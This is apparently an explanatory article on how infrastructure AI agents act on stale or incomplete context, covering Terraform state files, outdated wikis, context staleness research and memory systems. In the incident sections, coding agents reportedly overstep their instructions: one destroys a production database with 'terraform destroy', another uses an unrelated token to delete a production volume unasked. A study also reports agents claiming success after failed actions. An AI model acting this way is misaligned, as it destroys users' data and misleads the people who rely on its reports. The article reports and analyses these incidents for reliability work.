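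Each team connects its accounts and tools to an AWS Agent Space, and AWS keeps a separate map for each space. If finance runs the quarter-end job in an account that the platform team has not connected, the platform team's map may not show it. AWS warns that the agent might miss the cause of an incident if it lacks access to a critical account, but also that it performs worse if the space is too broad. AWS also says the map can include resources that the agent lacks permission to inspect. The agent uses the map to assess how far the effects of a proposed fix might spread, so these limits matter for changes as well as investigations.

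Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent takes dependencies from traces and finds connected resources through Azure Resource Graph, an inventory of a customer's resources. According to Microsoft's *Diagnose with Azure observability in Azure SRE Agent*, it estimates how far a problem could spread by looking for resources in the same resource group, virtual network or hosting plan. Resources that share these don't necessarily use each other, so the search could return a dozen resources that never read billing-archive and miss the quarter-end job, which sits in finance's own resource group. The agent can also read connected code repositories and write a summary of service dependencies, which might reveal the job if somebody connects finance's repository.

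Microsoft says that the agent learns its environment's layout in the first week. The quarter-end job runs in only one week out of thirteen, so the agent would probably have to learn about it that week from code or documents rather than traffic. The agent continues to learn afterwards, and Microsoft now offers connectors that let it inspect resources in AWS and Google Cloud, which could reveal users that an Azure-only map would miss.

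Google's App Topology provides data on resources and their relationships for investigations by Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's AI assistant, according to Google Cloud's *Query and correlate data*. Other agents can query it too. Google Cloud's *Run queries* lists several limits: Google does not support telemetry for every service, latency and error figures cover only the most recent hour, and the view of a single application omits resources that applications can share. This omission is a problem for deletions, because shared databases are the most likely to have users their owners don't know about.

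The related graph in Google's monitoring product has further gaps. Customers must add tracing code to their applications, and the graph shows at most 1,000 nodes or connections, according to Google Cloud's *View topology with Application Monitoring*. It includes trace connections only from projects in the same organisation, so it would omit connections from an outside auditor's project. It shows connections for Spanner and Firestore databases only while the database is not registered to an application, so registering a database would remove its connections from the graph.

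Vendors have built these maps largely for investigating incidents, when the failing service is usually busy and has recent traffic. A missing link may delay an engineer during an investigation, but before a deletion it can lead to data loss. Coverage is improving, at least at AWS. Since November, customers have been able to connect all or part of an AWS organisation to one Agent Space, and on December 2 AWS added a way to link separate Agent Spaces, with one as the consumer and the other as its dependency. The platform team's agent could use such a link to find out that finance depends on the team's systems. But customers have to set up both sides of the connection, so somebody must already know that the dependency exists.

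## State files and documents that no longer match the system

Dependency maps mostly fail by leaving things out. Records of a system, such as Terraform's state file or a company wiki, can also describe it wrongly. The system may have changed since the record was last updated, or an agent may be using the wrong copy.

### How Terraform decides what to create and destroy

Terraform compares the code, the state file (its record of the resources it manages) and the real resources in the cloud. The state file links each resource in the code to the real one. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of a server named "foo" in the code and identified as i-abcd1234 in the cloud. Only the state file records that these are the same server. Early prototypes of Terraform tagged the resources instead, but some resources don't support tags.

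Before it makes a plan, Terraform normally looks up every resource in the state file and updates the file with the current settings. It then compares the result with the code.

| In the code | In the state file | Exists in the cloud | What Terraform plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing, or a change to match the code |
| Yes | Yes | No | Create it again |
| Yes | No | Yes | Create a second one |
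| No | Yes | Yes | Destroy it |
| No | No | Yes | Nothing |

The command "terraform destroy" is simpler. It deletes everything in the state file.

Terraform's lookup corrects old settings in the state file, such as the size of a database that someone has enlarged by hand, but it can't find a database that the file omits. Some large companies skip the lookup because each request takes hundreds of milliseconds and cloud providers limit how many a customer can send. Terraform then relies on the settings it saved last time, however old they are.

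If the state file is missing, every resource in the code falls into the third row of the table, and Terraform plans to build a second copy of the whole system next to the existing one. An old file causes the same problem for anything engineers have added since. A swapped file can be dangerous even if every entry is accurate, because it determines what a destroy command deletes. These accidents happen easily because Terraform by default keeps the file in a local folder on the computer where it runs. HashiCorp, which develops Terraform, recommends that teams keep the file in shared storage with a lock, so that two people can't run Terraform at once. Terraform refuses to apply a saved plan that is older than the current state, but a destroy command doesn't need a saved plan.

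### The DataTalks.Club deletion

The website deletion in the OECD's incident monitor happened at DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses. Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) describes it first-hand. Grigorev wanted to move another website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. His coding agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two separate.

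At about 10 p.m. on February 26, 2026, he had the agent run Terraform. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. When he saw a long list of resources being created, he asked the agent why, and it answered that Terraform was running as if nothing existed. He cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev told the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those, using AWS's own commands. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of the Terraform folder, including the state file, from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the older one, and Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then reported that it couldn't finish the cleanup and would run "terraform destroy" instead, reasoning that Terraform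 had created the resources and so should remove them. That seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it continue.

By about 11 p.m. the course platform's database, network, servers and load balancers were gone. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. Its automated snapshots were also gone. Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console. AWS used it to restore the database about 24 hours after the deletion.

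The older state file described production correctly, which is why the command could delete the resources it listed. The outdated context was the belief about which resources the current file listed. Until the agent unpacked the archive, the current file covered the resources from the cancelled run, and destroying everything in it would have been a sensible way to clean up. Afterwards, running the same command in the same folder meant deleting production. The agent's reason for using the command applied in both cases, since Terraform had created the production resources too.

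Someone needed to check what was in the state file. Fresher information about production would not have helped, because Terraform's lookup would only have confirmed that each resource existed. Terraform normally lists the resources it is about to destroy and waits for a "yes", but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval.

Starting with the right state file would have prevented the duplicates but would not have made the destroy command safe. Grigorev had put both projects in one setup, so a complete file would have listed both. The agent's early advice was good, because with separate setups, destroying the new website would have left the courses alone. Terraform's commands act only on the selected workspace, according to HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform*.

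Grigorev writes that the incident "was my fault" because he delegated Terraform commands to the agent and relied on backups he had never fully tested. He now keeps the state file in shared storage, reads every plan and runs the commands himself, and he has added separate backups and deletion protection. His verdict is somewhat generous to the agent. He had asked it to compare the archive with the new resources and delete only the duplicates, but the agent overwrote the state file and chose a broader command.

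### Drift between code and reality

Terraform code can fall behind the system even with the right state file. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews at a major cloud provider about why engineers make changes outside Terraform. During an outage, they use whatever tool is quickest. When they tune performance, they may try many settings, and editing and deploying code for each one would be slow. They also switch on extra logging while they debug a live system. The code drifts from the system if nobody copies the lasting changes back into it.

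Terraform treats the code as correct, so it undoes manual changes the next time someone applies the code. Suppose finance moves the quarter-end job to a new server, and an engineer uses the web console to open billing-archive's firewall to that server. A month later, an agent applies an unrelated update. Terraform's plan includes a line that closes the firewall again, but it doesn't include the reason it was opened. If the agent approves the plan, the job fails at the end of the quarter because the new server can't reach billing-archive.

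Firefly (2026), which sells drift detection, surveyed hundreds of infrastructure professionals and found that 48% of teams change production outside their code several times a week. One in five have no process for detecting or repairing drift, and only 7% can repair it automatically in under an hour. Firefly also reports that 35% of respondents tied drift to multiple costly incidents in the past year, but Firefly's *The State of IaC 2026* (2026), a summary of the same survey, reports that a third tied it to one costly incident. A vendor's survey is weak evidence about the causes of outages. The 48% figure is more believable, because people usually know whether their team makes manual changes.

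The simplest way to find drift is to run a Terraform plan without applying it and look for changes that nobody requested. This misses resources created by hand, because they are in neither the code nor the state file. Some commercial tools find these resources by repeatedly scanning the whole cloud account, but that takes many requests, and a change can go unnoticed until the next scan.

Audit logs offer another way, because the large providers log the API calls that every tool makes. Yang and colleagues built NSync, an agent that works from these logs. It discards calls that only read data, then labels the rest as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. It ignores changes that cancel out, such as a test server that someone created and later deleted. Finally, it edits the Terraform code to match the remaining changes and checks a read-only report for any differences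 left.

The researchers tested NSync on 372 drift scenarios in five real Terraform projects. At least one of its three attempts was correct 97% of the time, compared with 71% for a general-purpose Claude agent. On the first attempt, the figures were 80% and 49%. The first-attempt figures are probably a better guide to practice, because a company has no reference solution to show which of three attempts is correct. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

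NSync is built on the assumption that every manual change should stay, and Yang and colleagues leave the choice between keeping and reverting a change to future work. That choice is the harder problem, because a drift report shows that the code and the system differ but not which is right. In billing-archive's firewall, the code is out of date. If an engineer had opened a port for debugging and forgotten to close it, the system would be wrong. The agent can at least use the audit log to identify the account that made the change, which may give it someone to ask.

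A drift check can also fail because a tool returns bad data. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of agents that must examine each property of a system with at least two different tools before reaching a conclusion. The researchers altered one tool at a time so that it returned an empty result, as a crashed monitoring program might. An ordinary single agent completed 27.3% of the tasks under these conditions, and RIVA completed 50.0%. When all the tools worked, the single agent completed 28.0% and RIVA completed 43.8%.

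Oddly, RIVA did better with a broken tool than without one, so the two sets of results may not be comparable. The tasks also came from a benchmark for diagnosing incidents, which differs somewhat from comparing a system with its code. Checking one tool against another still seems sound, provided that the tools have separate sources. On Grigorev's new computer, two Terraform commands that relied on the same missing state file would both have reported that nothing existed, while a direct query to AWS would have found the course platform.

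### The outdated wiki page at Amazon

Terraform can compare its state file with the cloud, but most wikis have no automatic way to check a page against the system it describes. On March 10, 2026, Amazon held a meeting about recent outages of its retail website. Amazon said in a public statement that in one of these outages, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The statement doesn't identify the outage or describe the advice.

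Amazon published the statement to dispute press reports. The Financial Times had seen a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays the newspaper's reports that someone deleted a reference to AI from a document before the meeting and that there were four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that a senior vice president planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

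Amazon replies that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it has not introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports 6.3 million lost orders from an outage on March 5. These accounts don't connect that outage to the wiki page, so the damage caused by the page's outdated advice is unknown.

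Amazon also maintains that the cause of the wiki incident was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one engineer's error spread too far. That is a fair criticism of the systems, but the AI tool's advice still contributed to the error. The engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly, but wiki pages usually show their last edit date. An AI tool's summary may leave that out, so the engineer may have had less reason to be suspicious.

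### Why search favours a relevant page over a current one

An AI tool that answers questions from a wiki usually relies on retrieval, where software searches the documents and puts the best matches into the model's context. Many retrieval systems turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. They do the same with the question and return the closest passages. "Billing-archive is retired" and "finance reads billing-archive every quarter" are both close to the question "Is billing-archive in use?", and the calculation doesn't favour the newer one. *TEMPS* (2026) traces this weakness partly to the models that produce embeddings, which aren't trained to distinguish one time from another.

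*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested whether search finds the current version of a fact, using 468 facts that had changed over the years, such as which team an athlete played for. The system stored every version, and the correct answer was always the current one. An embedding search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time and the current version first 46%. Each fact had about two versions on average, so the search did about as well as picking a version at random.

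*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan et al., 2025) reports a similar result for keyword search over old and new versions of Wikipedia articles. The top five results included an outdated version for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Adding a penalty for age lowered these figures to 50% and 70%, so the penalty removed current pages that the model needed as well as outdated ones.

Models often accept an outdated document even when they can answer correctly without it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without any documents, but got 74 of the 83 wrong when given one outdated document per question. Two smaller models abandoned 30% and 37% of their correct answers when the prompt included the document, and 66% and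 75% when the prompt also told them to follow it. Operations agents often have similar instructions to follow the runbook.

Unlike a model answering medical questions, an infrastructure agent can often check a document against the live system. But it has less knowledge of its own to fall back on. Although a model may have learned during training that doctors no longer recommend a certain drug, it can't have learned who reads billing-archive.

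### What dates, owners and expiry marks achieve

In Murshed's test, sorting search results by date did not reliably improve accuracy when the models couldn't see the dates. Sorting put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the outdated versions were still among the five statements that the model read. One model's accuracy fell from 56% to 33% after the sorting, and another's rose only from 61% to 68%. When Murshed also showed the year of each statement, both models reached about 95%.

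Ahmed and colleagues found dates much less useful. They gave the model a single old document and changed only the supposed current date, from before the guidance changed to after. The answers changed only modestly. If the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, a large Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. A large Llama model switched in 47 of 50 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table.

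The two results are compatible because the model in Murshed's test usually saw both versions, and the years showed which was newer. When the model has only one document, the date shows only when somebody wrote it, so the model has to guess whether the document still applies.

The finance engineer who pointed the quarter-end job at billing-archive never wrote a newer wiki page about the database, so there is only one page and sorting by date wouldn't help. The page's writer couldn't have set an accurate expiry date, because nobody knew then that finance would start using the database a year later. The writer could have added a review date, after which the retrieval software would mark the page as unconfirmed. That wouldn't reveal the quarter-end job, but an agent that reads "unconfirmed" instead of "retired" has a reason to look further before it deletes anything.

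Dates can also mislead. If someone fixes a typo on an old page, the wiki shows a recent edit although nobody has checked whether the rest is still true. A separate field for the date of the last check would avoid this. Ahmed and colleagues found that when a method ranked documents partly by date, the share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the ranking.

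An owner's name lets an agent ask a person, who may know things nobody has written down. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends that retrieval systems record each document's source, validity period and trust level, and whether newer evidence exists. These recommendations are sensible, but there is little evidence on how many mistakes an owner field prevents.

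Removing outdated versions works very well if software can identify them. When Murshed's system replaced each old statement as the new one arrived, both models answered more than 97% of questions correctly, even without dates. The system identified old statements by matching exact names, so when later statements used shortened names, it ranked the current version first for 17% of questions, down from 97%. More flexible matching recovered most of the loss. A company wiki would cause the same problem if it called a database billing-archive on one page and "the old invoice database" on another.

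Companies can also update documents after incidents. D'Antonio, Xie and Guo (2026), in *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents*, studied a team whose software compared the guidance it had given during each incident with what the engineers finally did, then suggested changes to the runbooks, which people wrote and reviewed. Over 17 weeks the collection grew from 57 documents to 78, but the researchers measured only how the text changed, not whether later incidents went better. This process also needs an incident to show that a document is out of date. For the billing-archive page, that incident would probably be the quarter-end job failing, weeks after the agent had deleted the database.

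## Old tool results that stay in the agent's context

An agent can read an accurate source and still act on outdated information later, because it keeps using its own copy. The software that runs the agent, often called the runtime, stores each tool result in a history. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the runtime resends this history as text with every call. A result from 9:00 reaches the model at noon in the same words, next to results that are seconds old.

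Suppose the agent cutting the cloud bill starts by listing the company's scheduled jobs and finds none that uses billing-archive. While it spends the next three hours resizing servers, a finance engineer adds the quarter-end job. When the agent returns to billing-archive, its context still contains the old job list. A single request to the scheduler would show the new job, but nothing in the context gives the agent a reason to send one.

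Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) found in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* that models are poor at judging whether an old tool result is still reliable. They wrote conversations in which time passes between a tool result and a follow-up question, and asked people whether the assistant should call the tool again or answer from the earlier result. They then compared 18 models with the human answers, using a score on which guessing earns 50%. The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with them. Timestamps made most models call tools more often even when the old answer was fine. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Newer models may do better, since the models tested were from 2025 or earlier and training small models on such judgements helped a great deal.

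### When an observation counts as stale

Liu and colleagues define staleness precisely. Let p be the prompt, a_i the agent's action at step i, and o_i the result. Before step j, the context is

C_j = (p, a_1, o_1, …, a_{j−1}, o_{j−1}).

If action a_i read a resource R, then o_i = read_i(R). The observation o_i is stale at step j if

o_i ∈ C_j and o_i ≠ read_j(R).

In other words, the old result is still in the context, but reading the same resource now would return something different.

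This definition doesn't depend on age. A job list can become stale within ten seconds, or stay current for three hours if nobody changes the jobs. Runtimes that clear old results usually do so by age or size because these are easy to measure. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) uses "stale" for any result outside a window of recent turns, while noting that such a result may still be useful. Clearing by age might remove an outdated job list, but it also removes old results that are still correct and keeps recent ones that are wrong.

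The definition doesn't cover sources that are themselves out of date, such as the wiki page that lists billing-archive as retired. It is also too strict for measurements. Processor load changes constantly, so nearly every reading is stale within a minute, but the difference rarely matters. A working system therefore needs a rule for which changes make a result stale.

### How Concord repairs the context

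Liu and colleagues built Concord, a layer between the runtime and the resources an agent reads. They borrowed the idea from cache coherence, which keeps different processors' copies of the same memory consistent.

When a tool result enters the context, Concord registers it as a block and records the source, the version, the part the agent read (such as lines 10 to 20 of a file) and the block's position in the context. When a source changes, Concord looks up every block that came from it, including blocks in other agents' contexts, and marks the ones that overlap the change as stale. An edit to line 300 would not make the block from lines 10 to 20 stale.

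Concord can then replace the block with the current text, add a warning to it, omit it from later prompts, or force the agent to read the source again before continuing. The prototype handles only local files. It updates the block in place after a small edit, but after a larger one it removes the old text and requires a new read. A change to one number, like the free-shipping threshold in the online shop, would normally count as small.

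To test Concord, the team took 40 questions from HotpotQA, a question set whose answers combine facts from several documents. They put the documents in a folder and altered facts that the answer depended on, such as a date. As soon as the agent had read the false version, the test software restored the original, leaving the false version only in the agent's context. The agent could search and read files, and its answer counted only if it matched the original documents.

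The team compared Concord with three alternatives. The first did nothing, the second alerted the agent that the file had been modified, and the third gave the agent a diff tool, which shows old and new text side by side. With the diff tool, the agent could not answer until it had looked at an up-to-date comparison. The table shows correct answers out of 40, with total tokens (the units of text that models process) in brackets.

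| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 (590,000) | 15 (409,000) | 24 (563,000) |
| Alert | 26 (610,000) | 23 (431,000) | 31 (621,000) |
| Diff tool | 36 (1,079,000) | 31 (663,000) | 38 (903,000) |
| Concord | 40 (503,000) | 40 (390,000) | 40 (525,000) |
| Files never altered | 40 (285,000) | 40 (220,000) | 40 (411,000) |

Across the three models, Concord used 46% fewer tokens than the diff tool. It also used fewer than doing nothing.

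### Why an alert recovers so little

The alert identified the file that had changed but did not include its new contents. In the GLM runs, the agent reread a file after the alert in 18 of the 40 tasks and answered 17 of those correctly. It answered only 6 of the other 22 correctly, no better than without an alert. The tasks in which it reread a file may have been easier, so the comparison does not prove that rereading improved the answers, but the simplest explanation is that an alert helps only if it leads to a new read.

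A model can still answer wrongly after seeing the correct text if the old text remains in its context. With the diff tool, GLM got 9 of 40 questions wrong, even though it had to look at the restored sentence before answering. Concord leaves no outdated sentence in the context for the model to repeat.

Agents also tend to repeat old requests after a tool changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail service, then changed one detail of the service without notice. One change renamed the field for a meeting's participants from "attendees" to "guests". The service still accepted requests with the old field but ignored that field, so it stored a meeting with no participants. Agents new to the task succeeded 88% to 100% of the time when the documentation was complete. Agents that had done the earlier task mostly repeated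 their old request, even when the tool's description listed the new field, and nearly always reported success.

The remedies differed widely in effect, measured here as the share of final tasks that experienced agents completed correctly:

| Addition | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Notice that the service was updated | 50% |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% |
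| The same instruction, next to the request | 99% |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% |

When the instruction to check was in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), agents followed it in the earlier task but skipped it in the final one. Every agent checked when the instruction was next to the request. To get an agent to recheck billing-archive, a runtime should therefore probably put the instruction beside the deletion request. But when the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, success stayed at 25% even when agents read it.

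Reading back the result worked in both cases, though less well with the poor documentation (69%), and it more than doubled the number of model calls. It is also of little use for deletions, because the agent only learns that a database, for example, is already gone. With a calendar entry, it can still add the missing guests.

### From test files to live infrastructure

Concord's perfect score comes from a small, constructed test of 40 tasks, so its true failure rate could still be about 7%. The tasks were questions about text files, and no agent changed any infrastructure. The prototype detects only edits made through one file-editing tool, so it would miss a change that an engineer made in another program.

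Cloud settings might be fairly easy to add, since the large providers log the requests that change them. Connection counts are harder, because the quarter-end job can connect without anyone editing anything. Software would have to poll the database, and Liu and colleagues warn that polling can miss rapid changes. If finance adds the job to a scheduler that the agent has never read, the agent's context is incomplete rather than stale, and refreshing what it has already seen won't reveal the job.

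Concord also doesn't revise the conclusions the agent has drawn from its observations. If the agent wrote "delete billing-archive" in its plan before the job list changed, Concord would correct the list but leave the plan unchanged. Repairing the plan would require a record of which observations the plan relied on.

### Summaries made when the context runs out

On a long task, a summary may replace the history, including the observations. A line in the summary such as "no scheduled job uses billing-archive" then has no link to the job list it came from. The definition of a stale observation doesn't cover this line, because no tool returns that sentence for comparison. Concord doesn't track it either.

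Summaries also omit rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild a program from its behaviour under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, and by the tenth about two were missing. For models with large context windows, task scores barely changed when the runtime summarized more often, so the loss was not visible in the scores. The agents could reread their files, but the rules existed only in the context.

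Salle and colleagues found that summaries of real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An infrastructure agent's instruction "don't touch anything finance uses" is at risk of being dropped this way if somebody typed it into the chat. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints, though that test used mostly smaller models. Extracting the constraints separately and pinning them in the context preserved most of them.

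### Notes kept between sessions

Many agents save notes for later sessions, and a later note can make an earlier one wrong without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 invented conversation histories between a user and an assistant. In some, the new fact concerned the same thing as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle set up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, it affected the old fact indirectly, as when a user who cycled to work broke a leg. Each history came with three questions. One asked directly whether the old fact still held, one was worded as if it did, and one was an ordinary request that needed the new fact.

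The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of the 1,200 answers right, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. Gemini's results depended heavily on the question:

| Question | New fact on the same subject | New fact with an indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Is the old fact still true? | 92% | 69% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Request that needs the new fact | 71% | 55% |

The middle row is the most worrying for infrastructure. "Since billing-archive is retired, delete it and its snapshots" has the same form as the requests that Gemini usually accepted. A model might carry out that instruction even if it would correctly answer "no" when asked "is billing-archive still retired?"

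Finding the newer note didn't solve the problem. The memory system LightMem retrieved the new evidence for most questions, but even with that evidence, it failed 99% of the time when the question assumed the old fact. Chao and colleagues had more success with CUPMem, a prototype that checks whether each old note still holds as new information arrives, instead of waiting until somebody asks. It raised the score of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68%. The histories were about everyday life, and today's models would probably score higher, but the order of the three questions may well carry over.

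Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, also found that having the current fact in context isn't enough. They gave two small models the full history of conversations in which facts, rules and calculated values changed. Each model answered only 15% of 322 questions correctly. A memory that recorded which facts replaced or depended on others raised one model's score to 36%, with the largest gain coming from marking old values as superseded. The questions were deliberately full of traps, so these scores are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary work. Still, simply adding notes seems a poor policy. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that once earlier facts had reversed, memories that only accumulate entries did worse than no memory, while revoking contradicted entries kept accuracy up.

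### Noticing a change and correcting the value

A memory system can detect that a value is out of date and then replace it with another wrong value. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure detection and replacement separately. They generated a year of email, calendar entries and other records for each of 20 invented people, and repeated the main tests on 20 more. A model used each person's records to derive 48 values to store. Most were plain facts, such as an employer, but six followed the person's own definitions. "Important contacts", for instance, might mean anyone with a certain number of meetings in a certain number of days.

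The benchmark then revises records, deletes them or changes the definitions. It also switches the model that writes the memory and moves the memory to another product, neither of which should change any value. Let m be the share of changed values that the memory fails to notice, r the share it gets right after noticing, and a the share that is right even though it didn't notice. The overall share of correct values is

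(1 − m)r + ma.

Noticing every change (m = 0) instead of none (m = 1) therefore improves the result by r − a. After a definition changed, the small model Qwen3.5-9B recalculated only 6.7% of the affected values correctly (r). A memory that never noticed the change had 7.5% right (a), so noticing did not help. When ordinary code did the recalculation, r was 100%, and a was 61.8% because new records sometimes triggered a recalculation even when the change went unnoticed. Noticing then improved the result by 38 percentage points. Larger models can do much better than Qwen. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recalculated 91.8% of the defined values correctly when it had every relevant record.

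A saved list of unused databases can become wrong even if no database has changed. If the company used to count a database as unused after 30 days without activity and now requires 93, a list saved under the old rule may include a database, such as billing-archive, that no longer qualifies. The agent needs to detect the new rule and rerun the query, rather than ask the model to correct the list from memory.

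Tracking a note's sources doesn't catch every change that makes the note outdated. When the memory system tracked only the records the model had cited, it missed 16.9% of the values that changed after revisions, mostly because a relevant record had arrived later. A note about billing-archive that cites last month's scheduled jobs would have the same weakness, because the quarter-end job wasn't among them.

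### Facts inherited from another agent

An agent that takes over another's work often receives more conclusions than it has time to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six one-line memories, each with a link to its source, and let them open two of the sources. One memory ruled out a discount because it had once hurt customer retention, but a newer record had withdrawn that ban. The models opened the relevant source in about one case in five, and 77% of their decisions followed the outdated ban. When the experimenter chose that source as one of the two to open, 145 of 150 decisions matched the current record, up from 34.

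Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory made little difference to what the models checked. A rule to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action worked much better, as did allowing four checks instead of two. The outdated memory in this experiment forbade something that had become acceptable, whereas the note on billing-archive permits something that has become dangerous. When the same memory contained no ban, the models checked it far more often, about 67% of the time. An agent planning a deletion may therefore check a note saying "retired" at a higher rate than the headline figure.

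Conditions can also be lost between agents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests in which memory systems merged notes and kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on how to use it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. For example, "delete billing-archive once finance agrees" could become "delete billing-archive". Storing each memory with a label recording its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

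*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a shared store that tracks where each fact came from and marks contradicted entries as inactive for every agent. That helps if the contradicting fact reaches the store, but a finance engineer who adds a job to a scheduler has no reason to write to the agents' memory. The agent that measured the connections could at least pass on its query, the date and the 30 days it covered, instead of the word "unused". The agent about to delete billing-archive could then rerun the query over a longer period.

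## How far stale context explains the known incidents

The billing-archive deletion is an invented example, designed so that the agent's false belief is the only cause. Real incidents tend to have several causes, and the companies involved often disagree about them. For each incident, it helps to ask what the agent believed, what was true, whether the agent could have looked it up, and what else had to fail before the mistake did damage.

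### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided by itself to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent deleted the production database with a single request.

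When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume and had not read Railway's documentation. This reply is weak evidence of what the agent believed beforehand, because the agent wrote it already knowing that the deletion was a mistake, and Crane's post does not include the agent's reasoning before the request. But the explanation is plausible, since deleting production would not have helped the agent repair staging.

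The agent could probably have found out which environment the volume belonged to. A token that could delete any volume could presumably also read that information, and the agent could have asked Crane. It apparently never checked, so no observation had gone stale. In the terms used for billing-archive, its picture was incomplete, and it filled the gap with an assumption.

Several other things had to fail. Railway's Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company's web dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older API endpoint the agent called deleted them at once. Crane says Railway's tokens cannot be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single environment, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account. Crane writes that he would never have stored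 the token if he had known what it could do, so he had an incomplete picture too. There were also standing rules against destructive commands, but the one the agent quoted concerned git, the version control system, so a literal reader might have thought it didn't cover a request to Railway.

Press reports conflict on the task and the damage. The AI-generated summary in OECD's incident monitor attributes the incident to a misinterpreted routine task and mentions significant data loss. Crane says the agent looked for a fix that nobody had asked for, and he doesn't describe it misunderstanding the task.

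Crane wrote his post about a day after the deletion, when the newest backup he could find was three months old. On April 27 he announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab also says the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

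The recovery depended on how the agent had deleted the data. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the same recovery. The customer was told that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguard covers the deletion of a whole volume. If the same false belief had led the PocketOS agent to delete the data with a database command, the loss might have been permanent.

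### The Kiro outage, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Four people told the Financial Times that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports their account and Amazon's replies.

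In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, so it does not deny that an AI tool was involved. The newspaper had also reported a second outage, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon said it was entirely false that this outage affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

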